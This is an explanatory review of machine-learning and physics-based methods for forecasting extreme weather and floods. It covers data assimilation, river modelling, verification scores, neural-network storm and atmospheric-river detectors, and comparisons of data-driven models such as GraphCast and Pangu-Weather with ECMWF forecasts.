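# Machine learning for extreme-weather and flood prediction: methods, skill and reliability compared with physics-based models

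## How weather and flood forecasts are made and scored

Machine learning for extreme-weather and flood prediction uses models fitted to past data to forecast storms, heat, cold, heavy rain and high rivers. For more than half a century, forecasters have used physics-based models, which solve equations for how air or water will behave. For weather, this is called numerical weather prediction. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, date the disruption of that approach to 2022, when data-driven models began to match it on global weather. Data-driven models learn from past data without having physical equations written into them, while hybrid models combine a learned part with a physics-based part. Some weather services now run several kinds side by side. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts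 (ECMWF), whose physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is the usual benchmark, launched a data-driven system, AIFS, in February 2025 (ECMWF, *Integrated Forecasting System*).

### The physics-based weather forecast

A forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, weather stations, ships and buoys measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, and every measurement has some error. Forecasters fill the gaps with a short forecast from the previous run, which they correct using the new observations. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* calls the short forecast the background and the corrected state the analysis. The next forecast starts from the analysis.

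The corrected value is a weighted average of the background and the observation. Suppose the background gives 18 °C at one point with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 20 °C with a typical error of 0.5 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the best weight on the observation is 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8, so the analysis is 18 + 0.8 × 2 = 19.6 °C. Its typical error is about 0.45 degrees, smaller than that of the background or the thermometer. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, weights backgrounds and observations this way for the whole globe over a window of time, so a satellite reading in one place can also correct the wind in another.

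The model starts from the analysis and calculates how the atmosphere will change. ECMWF's first technical newsletter, published in 1979 and quoted in ECMWF's history of its modelling, described the atmosphere as a compressible fluid that obeys the Navier-Stokes equation of fluid motion and the equations of thermodynamics. No one can solve these equations exactly for the real atmosphere, so the model divides the air into a grid, uses the current values to calculate how fast wind, temperature, pressure and moisture are changing, steps forward a few minutes and repeats the calculation. The current grid has points about 9 km apart and 137 levels from the ground upward.

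Much of the weather that people need warning of happens between those points. A thunderstorm's updraught, for example, may be narrower than one grid cell. The model represents such processes with parametrisations, simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of small-scale motion on the whole cell. They cover radiation, turbulence, clouds and convection (the rising of warm, moist air). Forecasts of rain, fog, gusts, lightning and the temperature two metres above the ground all depend on them, according to a lecture from ECMWF (2025). Convective rain is still a weak point. When ECMWF (2026) upgraded the IFS on 12 May 2026, it revised the convection scheme because the old one produced too much stationary rain and carried too little rain from sea to land.

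A finer grid helps with small storms, but it needs so much computing power that it usually covers only one region. The Danish weather service (DMI) runs a model with a 2 km grid to forecast small, dangerous events such as cloudbursts. According to DMI's *Forecast Data Weather Model HARMONIE DINI IG*, the model takes the conditions at the edges of its region from ECMWF's global model. An error in the large-scale forecast can therefore enter the regional one through its boundary.

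Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the analysis grow and can lead to quite different weather after several days. ECMWF expresses this uncertainty through the spread of an ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts for the same time. The control forecast starts from the best available analysis, and the other 50 have small changes to the starting state and the model. If 15 of the 51 forecasts predict more than 50 mm of rain in a town on Thursday, the raw probability is 15/51, or 29 percent.

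Published comparisons mostly use two physics-based benchmarks, ECMWF's ensemble (ENS) and its single high-resolution forecast (HRES). ECMWF removed HRES as a separate product in its May 2026 upgrade because it duplicated the ensemble's control forecast. Any comparison with HRES therefore applies to an earlier version of the system.

### Which hazards belong to which lead time

Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. The longest useful lead time depends largely on the size and lifetime of the weather system. A single thunderstorm may form and dissipate within an hour or two, while a large mid-latitude storm lasts for days, and signs of it appear in the analysis well before it strikes.

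| Range | Lead time | Typical hazards | Usual physics-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowcasting | minutes to about 6 hours | cloudbursts, hail, tornadoes, flash floods | radar with rapidly updated regional models |
| Short range | about 6 hours to 3 days | heavy local rain, damaging wind | regional models with grids of a few kilometres |
| Medium range | 3 to 15 days | tropical cyclones, windstorms, heat and cold waves, floods on large rivers | global ensembles |
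| Sub-seasonal | about 2 weeks to 2 months | raised odds of a hot, cold or wet spell | global ensembles on coarser grids |

The boundaries between forecast ranges are conventions that vary by service. ECMWF runs its ensemble out to 15 days twice a day and a coarser one out to 46 days once a day, according to Owens's *Integrated Forecasting System*. Longer forecasts are less specific. Messori and colleagues find that both physics-based and data-driven forecasts of extremes are generally weak beyond two weeks.

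Rain that falls upstream may take days to reach a city on a large river, so a flood forecast there is based partly on rain that has already fallen. A steep mountain stream can rise within hours of a storm, so a useful warning depends almost entirely on forecasting the rain.

### From rain to river flow

A process-based river model is the hydrological counterpart of a physics-based weather model. It tracks the water that enters as rain and snowmelt, leaves through evaporation and river flow, or stays in snow, soil and groundwater. A prominent example is LISFLOOD, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed. It simulates river flow for the European and Global Flood Awareness Systems (EFAS and GloFAS).

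*Hydrological auditing of LISFLOOD v4.1.1* (Moschini, Ficchí and Pistocchi, 2026) describes the parts of the LISFLOOD model. For each map cell, the model estimates snowmelt from temperature, subtracts the rain intercepted by leaves, and passes the remaining water into three soil layers and two groundwater stores. A routing scheme then moves the water that flows out of each cell down the river network, through lakes and reservoirs. The European version uses cells about 1.5 km wide and six-hour time steps.

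The step that matters most in a flood is the division of rain between soil and river. LISFLOOD makes it in three moves:

- Some water bypasses the soil and drains straight to groundwater. Its share of the available water is the relative saturation of the upper soil raised to a power p.
- The soil absorbs what it can of the rest. Its capacity is S/(b + 1) × (1 − saturated fraction)^((b + 1)/b), where S is the most water the upper two layers can hold and b is an empirical parameter.
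- Whatever remains runs off into the stream.

This example uses 40 mm of rain and the invented values S = 200 mm, p = 3 and b = 1. If the soil holds half the water it can and half of the cell is saturated, 5 mm bypasses the soil, 25 mm soaks in and 10 mm runs off. If both fractions are 80 percent, about 20.5 mm bypasses the soil, only 4 mm soaks in and about 15.5 mm runs off. The same storm sends about 55 percent more water into the stream when the ground is wetter, so flood forecasters need to know how wet the ground was beforehand.

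No instrument measures p or b, so modellers set them by calibration. They run the model over past years and adjust 14 parameters until the simulated flow fits river-gauge records, as judged by a measure such as the Kling-Gupta efficiency. To calibrate the versions of EFAS and GloFAS planned for 2026, Grimaldi, Salamon and colleagues used 2,318 discharge records in Europe and 5,230 worldwide (*A multi-purpose modelling framework for improved prediction of hydrological extremes*, 2026). Most rivers have no gauge. For an ungauged catchment (a drainage area without flow measurements), ECMWF estimates the parameters by regionalisation, which transfers information from gauged catchments.

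Physics-based river models are also fitted to data, and a good fit does not guarantee that a model represents the internal processes correctly. Moschini and colleagues tested six set-ups of LISFLOOD in northern Italy's Po basin, using 60 gauges. The operational set-up reproduced daily river flow best but tended to underestimate evaporation and the water that plants release. Set-ups without the bypass matched the expected long-term water balance better but reproduced daily flow less well. Errors in two internal flows can cancel out at the gauge, but they may not do so under conditions absent from the calibration period.

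Flood forecasters usually express the size of a flood as a return period, the average interval between events of at least that size. A 50-year flood has a 2 percent chance of happening in any one year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. According to CIMA Foundation's *GLOFAS Reporting Points*, GloFAS forecasts the probability that a river will exceed its 2-, 5- and 20-year levels up to 30 days ahead. ECMWF derived the levels for GloFAS version 4 from a simulated river climate for 1980 to 2022. Those 43 years contain on average about two 20-year floods per river, and fewer than one 50-year flood. Any statement about a rarer flood at a single place is therefore an extrapolation, whichever kind of model produces it.

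### What a data-driven model replaces

A data-driven weather model replaces the middle of the forecasting chain, where a physics-based model solves equations and applies parametrisations. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, note that most such models still start from a physics-based analysis, although the first ones to forecast directly from observations have appeared. The IFS upgrade of May 2026 changed the character of ECMWF's analyses, so Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had to test several ways of retraining AIFS to cope with its new starting point. A data-driven river model similarly maps weather and catchment properties to river flow without equations for soil and groundwater.

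The learned part is nearly always a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 0.5 × rain − 10), with rain in millimetres, gives 0 for 10 mm and 5 for 30 mm, a crude model of ground that absorbs the first 20 mm. A deep network stacks many layers of these units, each working on the output of the previous layer, and can approximate far more complicated relationships.

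Training is the search for good weights. It begins with arbitrary ones. The network makes a forecast for a past case, and a formula called the loss, often the squared error, measures how far the forecast lies from what happened. Calculus shows how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

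The program repeats this over many past cases. Developers then test the network on years held back from training, because a large network can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. Training takes a lot of computation, but according to Wessel and colleagues, the trained network can produce a new global forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer.

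The main worry about rare events also comes from this procedure, because the network's weights are fitted to the training data and rare situations contribute little to the loss. To predict a record-breaking event, one beyond the largest value at that place in the training or baseline period, the network must extrapolate beyond the examples it was fitted to. Messori and colleagues point out that physics-based models do not have this limit, because their equations hold for values nobody has yet observed. These models have other limits, including coarse grids, systematic biases and parametrisations that work well in ordinary weather but less well in extremes.

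### Reanalysis, the training material

A neural network needs decades of complete data, with a value at every grid point, to learn how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. Raw observations have gaps, and archived forecasts come from many different models. Reanalysis provides such data by running one fixed assimilation system over past observations. ECMWF describes it as blending those observations with short-range forecasts. Most global data-driven models learn from ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. Its successor, ERA6, is now in production and will cover more than 75 years, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues.

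The data-driven models inherit errors from physics-based modelling, because a physics-based model helped to produce every example they learned from. A reanalysis is an estimate, and the choice of estimate matters a great deal for extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted cases of record-breaking heat over land in 2022, where each case is one grid cell at one time. They found 622,799 cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. They consider the operational analysis more reliable because it has a finer grid, a newer model and more observations.

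Evaluators must choose which data to treat as the truth, and their choice can favour one type of model. Checking against ERA5 can favour the models trained on it, while checking against the operational analysis may favour the IFS. Messori and colleagues note that early studies also made comparisons unfair by starting the data-driven models from ERA5 and the physics-based ones from operational analyses. Weather station observations are a more independent check, but stations are dense in some countries and sparse in others.

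### Average error and skill

The most common score for a quantity such as temperature is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a World Meteorological Organization working group, includes ten temperature forecasts with errors of 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1 degrees. The squares add up to 100, so the mean square is 10 and the RMSE is 3.2 degrees. The average size of the errors is only 2.8 degrees. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight, and the 6-degree error accounts for more than a third of the squared total.

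An RMSE of 3.2 degrees would be poor on a tropical island and respectable in a continental winter. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, commonly persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (the long-term average for the date). The general formula is

skill = (score of forecast − score of reference) / (perfect score − score of reference)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse.

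Root-mean-square error (RMSE) can hide poor performance on dangerous days, even though it gives extra weight to large errors. For example, two temperature models might be tested over 1,000 days, 20 of them extremely hot. Model A has an RMSE of 2.0 degrees on ordinary days and 3.0 on the hot ones, while model B has an RMSE of 1.8 on ordinary days and 5.0 on the hot ones. Model B has the lower RMSE over all 1,000 days (1.92, compared with 2.02 for model A), but it is a much worse choice for heat warnings.

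### Scoring warnings

A warning is a yes-or-no forecast, and a contingency table counts its four possible outcomes. Suppose a town has heavy rain on 20 days out of 1,000, and its forecasters warn on 35 days:

| | Heavy rain | No heavy rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 14 hits | 21 false alarms | 35 |
| No warning | 6 misses | 959 correct negatives | 965 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of events that forecasters warned of: hits / (hits + misses) = 14/20 = 0.70. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event: false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 21/35 = 0.60. The critical success index (CSI) accounts for both misses and false alarms but excludes correct negatives: hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 14/41 = 0.34. Accuracy is the share of all days on which the forecast was right, here 973 out of 1,000.

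Now compare these forecasters with two who ignore the weather altogether:

| Forecast | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's forecasters | 97.3% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Never warn | 98.0% | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Warn every day | 2.0% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The forecast that never warns is the most accurate of the three, but it is useless. Compared with never warning, each hit adds one correct day and each false alarm removes one, so a warning system is more accurate only if its hits outnumber its false alarms. But for rare and dangerous events, people may reasonably accept several false alarms for each hit. The table also shows that the hit rate is misleading on its own, because warning every day makes it perfect.

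In the best-known real case, Sergeant John Finley issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 regions of the United States in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian research centre, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. Finley claimed an accuracy of 96.6 percent. *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) recounts that a critic named Gilbert replied in the same year that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2 percent.

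Finley's forecasts nevertheless had skill. They caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes (55 percent), whereas the same number of warnings issued at random would have caught about two. Stephenson also calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin for each tornado forecast and kept roughly half. His hits would have fallen from 28 to 14, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4 percent, which makes accuracy the wrong score for tornado forecasts.

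The false-alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false-alarm *rate*, which divides false alarms by all the days without an event. Finley's forecasts had a ratio of 72 percent and a rate of 2.6 percent. When events are rare, the rate is nearly always small because its denominator includes so many days without an event.

CSI has a weakness too, because it depends on how common the event is. If the town had 200 heavy-rain days instead of 20, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, CSI would rise from 0.34 to about 0.65, even though the forecasters would be no better at telling heavy-rain days from other days. Comparing two models by CSI is therefore fair for the same places, dates and threshold, but misleading across different climates.

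Rare events also mean small samples. With 14 hits in 20 events, a 95 percent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 0.48 to 0.86, so a rival system with 16 hits might be ahead by chance. JWGFVR recommends error bounds on scores, especially for rare events. Pooling data from many places and years enlarges the sample, but it can also weight the result toward the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather.

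### Scoring probabilities

Ensembles produce probabilities. A single probability forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a 30 percent chance of rain is compatible with both rain and dry weather. Over many forecasts, however, forecasters can check calibration, also called reliability, which is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast.

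An ensemble can fail this test by having too little spread among its members. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread matches the size of the error on average, so the ratio of spread to error is close to 1. For temperature over land in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 for the IFS ensemble at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 at five days. Weather services often correct such errors by post-processing, which applies a statistical or machine-learned adjustment to the finished forecast.

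The Brier score measures probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect. (A relative, the continuous ranked probability score, does the same for a whole range of values.) Return to the town with 20 heavy-rain days in 1,000:

- A forecast of 2 percent every day scores 0.0196. It is perfectly calibrated and tells the town nothing about which days to fear.
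- Suppose a better forecaster picks out 40 risky days, of which 12 turn out wet, gives each of them 30 percent, and gives the remaining days 0.8 percent. The score is 0.0163, a skill of 17 percent over the constant forecast.
- Someone who picks the same 40 days but gives each of them 60 percent scores 0.0199, which is worse than the constant forecast.

A good probability forecast thus has to separate risky days from safe ones and also give probabilities that match how often the event occurs. All three scores are close to zero because the event doesn't occur on most days, so any low probability is close to the outcome. JWGFVR warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill. Skill relative to climatology is therefore more informative than the raw score.

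Scoring only the days when an extreme occurred stops ordinary days from dominating the score, but it favours forecasters who warn too often, a bias statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If only the town's 20 wet days are scored, a forecaster who warns every day is never wrong, because the false alarms on the other 980 days aren't counted. Messori and colleagues note that studies of single famous disasters carry the same risk. A sounder method is to set the threshold in advance from each place's past climate and then score every forecast against it, including those for days when no extreme occurred.

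## Detecting storms and atmospheric rivers in gridded data

Storm detection marks where storms lie in an existing map of the atmosphere and does not itself predict them. The map may come from a reanalysis of past weather, a simulation of future climate or a forecast from another model. Climate scientists automate detection because their archives are too large to search by eye. One 27-year global simulation fills about 10 terabytes (Racah, Beckham et al., *ExtremeWeather*, 2016). Forecast evaluators use detection because a score computed point by point, such as RMSE, does not show whether a forecast contains the right storm with the right size and strength.

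Much of this work concerns atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of concentrated moisture that usually accompany the cold front of a mid-latitude storm. A typical one carries as much water as the Amazon, according to *Can data-driven weather models accurately forecast atmospheric rivers?* (Lopez-Marti, Olivetti and colleagues, 2025). In California they can bring half a year's precipitation, and the strongest cause floods.

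### Hand-written rules

Before 2016, detection meant writing down thresholds. One widely used program, the Toolkit for Extreme Climate Analysis (TECA), searches for points where pressure, temperature and wind all fall within set limits, then links the points that belong to the same storm at successive times. Kurth, Treichler and colleagues (2018), in *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, describe a typical rule for atmospheric rivers:

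1. Calculate the integrated vapour transport (IVT) at every grid point. IVT is the flow of water vapour through the whole depth of the atmosphere, (1/g) × |∫ q V dp|, where q is specific humidity, V the horizontal wind, p pressure and g gravity. If the air above one square metre holds 30 kg of vapour and all of it moves at 15 metres per second, IVT is 450 kg per metre per second.
2. Keep only the points above the 95th percentile of IVT.
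3. Join neighbouring points into regions, and keep the regions that are long, narrow and in the mid-latitudes.

One rule for tropical cyclones first finds a centre and a radius from pressure, temperature and vorticity (the local spin of the air). It then marks the surrounding points where vapour, wind and rain exceed set thresholds. A rule for fronts usually searches for a line across which temperature changes sharply. Fronts are harder to detect because they hardly show up in flat maps of temperature or pressure, as Liu, Correa and colleagues (2016) point out in *Application of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Detecting Extreme Weather*.

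Every step uses a number that somebody chose. For example, a band of moisture could have an IVT of 450 at each end and 300 in the middle. A rule with a threshold of 250 would find one river, while a threshold of 350 would give two. If the stricter rule also requires a length of 2,000 km, it may find none. *ClimateNet* (Prabhat, Kashinath and colleagues, 2021) cites two projects that ran many rules on the same data. Counts of atmospheric rivers differed by up to a factor of ten, and counts of mid-latitude storms by a factor of three to seven.

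### How a learned detector works

A learned detector is a neural network trained on maps in which the storms are already marked. The network treats each map as an image with one channel for each variable, such as pressure, humidity or the eastward wind, just as a colour photograph has one channel each for red, green and blue. The images in the ExtremeWeather dataset have 16 channels and 768 × 1,152 points.

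The network's main operation is convolution, which slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values underneath at each position. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 might slide along a row of water-vapour values 20, 20, 45, 20, 20. Centred on the 45, the filter gives −20 + 90 − 20 = 50. Centred on either neighbour, it gives −25, which the network replaces with zero. Where all the values underneath are equal, it gives zero. This filter therefore responds to a narrow moist band wherever the band lies. Real filters are two-dimensional and cover all channels at once, and training sets their weights.

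Between convolutions, the network usually coarsens the image, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Later filters then cover a wider area and combine simple features within it, such as low pressure and the wind circling around it. In Racah and colleagues' network, each prediction uses a square of 192 × 192 points, nearly 5,000 km across.

The last layers produce one of three kinds of output:

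- **A class** for the whole image, such as "cyclone" or "no cyclone".
- **Boxes** around the storms. Racah and colleagues divide the globe into 216 squares. For each one, their network predicts how far a storm's box differs from that square in position and size, how likely it is that there is a storm at all, and which type it is.
- **A mask**, which assigns every pixel to a class such as cyclone, atmospheric river or background.

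As with tornado forecasts, a mask network that never marks a storm would be right most of the time, because 94 percent of the pixels in ClimateNet are background. Developers counter this by weighting the loss. The usual loss for one pixel is

loss = −w × ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class and w is a weight for that class. Suppose that 94 percent of pixels are background and 0.5 percent are cyclone. If w is the inverse of each class's frequency, a cyclone pixel counts 188 times as much as a background pixel. Prabhat and colleagues say that such weights cause numerical problems, and that they used the "squared inverses" instead. Squaring would raise the ratio to about 35,000, so they probably mean inverse square roots, which lower it to about 14.

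Weighting also lowers the probability at which the network marks a storm. With two classes and a weight ratio of 14, a well-trained network labels a pixel as part of a cyclone when the true probability exceeds about 7 percent. Its masks therefore tend to be too large, and its outputs are not calibrated probabilities.

### From cropped patches to pixel masks

Liu and colleagues were the first to apply deep learning to this task. They cut patches from climate simulations and reanalyses, some centred on an event and some without one, and trained a separate small network for each type of event. The labels came from TECA's thresholds and from experts who marked events by hand.

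| Event | Patch size (points) | Variables | Patches with / without event | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone | 32 × 32 | 8 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 99% |
| Atmospheric river | 148 × 224 | 2 | 6,500 / 6,800 | 90% |
| Front | 27 × 60 | 3 | 5,600 / 6,500 | 89% |

The networks mostly missed weak cyclones without a clear pressure minimum, and atmospheric rivers that were faint or lay beside a rotating storm. The test was easier than a real search because about half of the patches contained an event. The river network found 93 percent of the atmospheric rivers and wrongly marked 10.7 percent of the patches without one. At those rates, if only one patch in 20 held an atmospheric river, 69 percent of the network's detections would be false alarms.

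Racah and colleagues moved from patches to images of the whole globe. The ExtremeWeather dataset holds 78,840 images from a simulation of 1979 to 2005, half of them with TECA labels for four storm types. The labels have known gaps. For example, they include atmospheric rivers only near the United States. Some areas treated as background therefore contained real storms, so the team halved the weight of the background term in the loss. They also trained some networks to reconstruct the input images, which requires no labels.

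They judged a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the labelled box divided by the total area the two cover. IoU is a strict measure. If two equal squares are offset by a fifth of their width both sideways and upward, they share 64 percent of their area, but their IoU is only 0.47.

The best network reached a mean average precision of 53 percent when an IoU of 0.1 was enough for a match. (Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged as the detector's confidence threshold is lowered to find more events.) When a match required an IoU of 0.5, its score fell to 7 percent overall and to zero for atmospheric rivers. The network located storms roughly but had trouble adjusting the size of its boxes, and it drew nearly all of them 64 points wide, too small for an atmospheric river and too big for a tropical depression.

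Unlabelled images did help with tropical cyclones, raising average precision at the looser threshold from 50 to 56 percent in a network that processed several time steps together. Racah and colleagues conclude that a storm's development over time helps to identify it. Their results only partly support this, because without the reconstruction task, a larger network that treated each time step separately did slightly better on tropical cyclones (52 percent, compared with 50).

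Masks avoid the problem of box size. Kurth and colleagues trained two mask networks on about 63,000 labelled maps, using up to 27,360 graphics processors on the Summit supercomputer. Their best IoU was about 73 percent, but it fell to about 55 percent when they trained with very large batches of maps. The advance was mainly in computing, since the labels still came from threshold rules like those above.

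Prabhat and colleagues set out to replace rule-based labels with ones drawn by experts. About 80 weather and climate scientists outlined cyclones and atmospheric rivers on maps from a climate simulation, and a smaller team corrected mistakes, such as a triangular area on the equator labelled as an atmospheric river. This produced 459 labelled versions of 219 maps for training and testing. The team trained one network on the experts' outlines and another on 51,200 maps with rule-based labels, then compared each network's masks with new labels of the same kind as its training labels.

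| IoU | Mean of three classes | Background | Tropical cyclone | Atmospheric river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on rules, against rules | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Network trained on experts, against experts | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| One expert against another | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The means are flattering, because a network that never marked a storm would still score about 0.31 from the background alone.

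### What a detection score measures

The network trained on rules scores about twice as high on rivers in these figures, but its score only measures how well it copies a rule. The rule always gives the same answer for the same map, so a network can copy it closely, including its mistakes. Experts are less consistent. Two of them agree on a river with an IoU of only 0.34, which limits how high any network can score against their labels.

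The network trained on experts' outlines scored 0.39 on atmospheric rivers, slightly higher than the experts' overlap with one another. This is not evidence that it finds rivers better than experts do, because a network trained on many people's outlines tends toward a compromise, which usually overlaps with each outline more than two individual outlines overlap with each other. The test set also had only 19 labelled images. Prabhat and colleagues do prefer the expert-trained network, but they judged it by looking at the maps, since no instrument records the true edge of an atmospheric river.

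The score against the rules is also less reliable because the team drew the training and test maps at random from the same simulations. The simulations save a map every three hours and storms last for days, so many test maps probably showed a storm that was also in the training maps, a few hours earlier or later.

The experts mostly agreed on whether a storm was present but disagreed about its edges, so storm counts are more reliable than estimates of storm area. Comparisons are more reliable still if the same detector processes both datasets, because part of its bias cancels out. Prabhat and colleagues ran their detector on simulations of the recent climate and of a world 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. In the Gulf of Mexico, the number of days with a tropical cyclone fell from 40.1 to 37.7 a year, while rainfall per cyclone day rose by 18.8 percent. A different detector might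 well give different totals but a similar direction of change.

### Running detectors on forecasts

By 2025, evaluators were using both rule-based and learned detectors to check weather forecasts. They run the same detector on a forecast and on a reanalysis for the same time, then compare the storms it marks. Lopez-Marti and colleagues used three rule-based detectors, PIKART, TempestExtremes and 350-IVT. Davis, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used a learned detector, CG-Climate, in *Physics-Based Versus AI Weather Prediction Models*. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a public set of test cases, includes its own tracker. These evaluations have no detector in common, so their results are hard to combine.

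Lopez-Marti and colleagues tested two global data-driven models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, against HRES. The forecasts covered 2020, a year outside the models' training data, with lead times of 1 to 10 days and ERA5 as the truth. At individual grid points, the data-driven models had an IVT error similar to that of HRES or slightly lower, especially in the tropics. The rivers themselves were another matter, because the errors depended on the detector:

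| Detector | Number of rivers, all models | River area in HRES | River area in data-driven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIKART | too many, more so at long lead times | up to 5% too large at short lead times | up to 9% too small at day 10 |
| TempestExtremes | too few, more so at long lead times | slightly too small | slightly too large |

The team suggests that the two methods respond differently to smoother forecasts because of how they set their thresholds. TempestExtremes requires IVT to stand out sharply from its surroundings by a fixed amount, so fewer places qualify as forecasts become smoother. PIKART sets its threshold relative to the large-scale background, so it still detects weaker bands, and it counts a band that has broken into pieces as several rivers.

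They also computed the F1 score, 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), for every grid point. HRES did relatively better with PIKART, which has the strictest shape criteria of the three detectors, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. In their review, Messori and colleagues give HRES a "clear advantage" under geometric detectors, which is a stronger claim than the study's own conclusion. Up to five days ahead, all three models captured the main features of the atmospheric river that fed Storm Dennis, which caused damage in Britain in February 2020.

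HRES had a clearer lead on the west coast of the United States, where Davis and colleagues compared it with five data-driven models in 152 daily forecasts from November 2023 to March 2024. HRES detected atmospheric rivers best for the first four days of the forecast, after which Pangu-Weather matched it and the others lagged slightly. Microsoft's Aurora had some of the lowest errors for individual variables but the worst detection score.

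The researchers described the method in an earlier talk, *Do AI models produce better atmospheric river forecasts than physics-based models?* (2025). A forecast atmospheric river counted as a hit if its centre lay within 1,000 km of a river in ERA5, and a limit of 500 km gave similar results. They offered several possible reasons for the gap. The data-driven models have a coarser grid than HRES (0.25 degrees against 0.1) and fewer vertical levels (13, or 37 in GraphCast, against 137). Their training also smooths the forecasts, and the training data may have included too few rivers from that coast.

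*Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models* (Swenson, Moore and Mahoney, 2026) compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with two physics-based models, the IFS and the American GFS, over the North Pacific in winter. Rivers in the data-driven forecasts were "slightly too weak and too small" compared with both reanalysis and the physics-based forecasts. Messori and colleagues add that those rivers were also too smooth, although the same models predicted IVT at individual grid points and the rivers' location better than the physics-based models did.

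*Extreme Weather Bench*, by contrast, found that data-driven models beat HRES in almost all cases when scored with CSI on the overlap between forecast and ERA5 atmospheric-river areas. They also placed the river's centre at landfall more accurately in North America, but less accurately in Europe and Australia, where there were fewer cases. In one example, AIFS's forecast three days before landfall matched the river better overall than those of the other data-driven models, but missed an area of intense moisture transport over British Columbia that HRES predicted.

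Davis and colleagues also used CSI, but they counted whole rivers, whereas the benchmark measures area. Over grid cells, CSI is the same as IoU, and it can favour a forecast river that is too small. Suppose the real river is 400 km wide. A forecast river of the right width but 200 km off to one side overlaps it by 200 km out of a combined 600 km, a score of 0.33. One with the right centre but half the width overlaps it by 200 km out of 400 km and scores 0.50, even though it may carry less than half the water. If the narrower river is also weak, a detector may not mark it at all, and a count of whole rivers then records a miss. A data-driven model can therefore score higher than a physics-based one on one version of CSI and lower on the other.

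### Detectors designed for physics-based output

Messori and colleagues object to all such comparisons because developers designed many of the detectors for reanalyses and the output of physics-based models, which may favour physics-based forecasts. The results from PIKART and TempestExtremes show that the concern is reasonable, since changing the detector reversed the sign of the area error for the same forecasts. The concern also applies to learned detectors. ClimateNet's experts drew their outlines on output from a physics-based climate model, so a network trained on those outlines learns only from rivers with that model's level of detail.

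The objection does not explain everything, however. If GraphCast and Pangu-Weather accurately reproduced the rivers in ERA5, their training data, a detector designed for reanalysis would work well on their output. Lopez-Marti and colleagues also compared the overall distribution of IVT values, which requires no detector. All three models produced too few very high values, and GraphCast and Pangu-Weather fell further short of ERA5 than HRES did. The evidence that their rivers are too weak is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are too small.

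The weakness may not be inherent in learning from data. Messori and colleagues cite a regional data-driven model with a 6 km grid that captured extreme rain from atmospheric rivers better than both the IFS and the 31 km data-driven global model from which it was derived. A finer grid can represent a narrower and more intense band of moisture, whether the model is data-driven or physics-based.

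## Why training on average error weakens extremes

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather produced too few very high values of vapour transport, and one likely cause is their training loss. Most early data-driven weather models learned by minimising the squared or absolute error of a single forecast. When the future is uncertain, the forecast with the smallest expected error is a compromise between the possible outcomes, so it is milder than the worst of them.

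### The mean of the possible outcomes

Suppose a forecaster must give one number, f, for tomorrow's rain, Y. If E stands for the average over everything that could happen, the expected squared error has two parts:

E(f − Y)² = variance of Y + (f − mean of Y)²

The variance does not depend on f. The other part is zero only when f equals the mean. The best forecast by this measure is therefore the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the current weather.

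If 0 mm and 40 mm are equally likely, the conditional mean is 20 mm:

| Forecast | Squared error if dry | Squared error if 40 mm falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 20 mm | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 40 mm | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |

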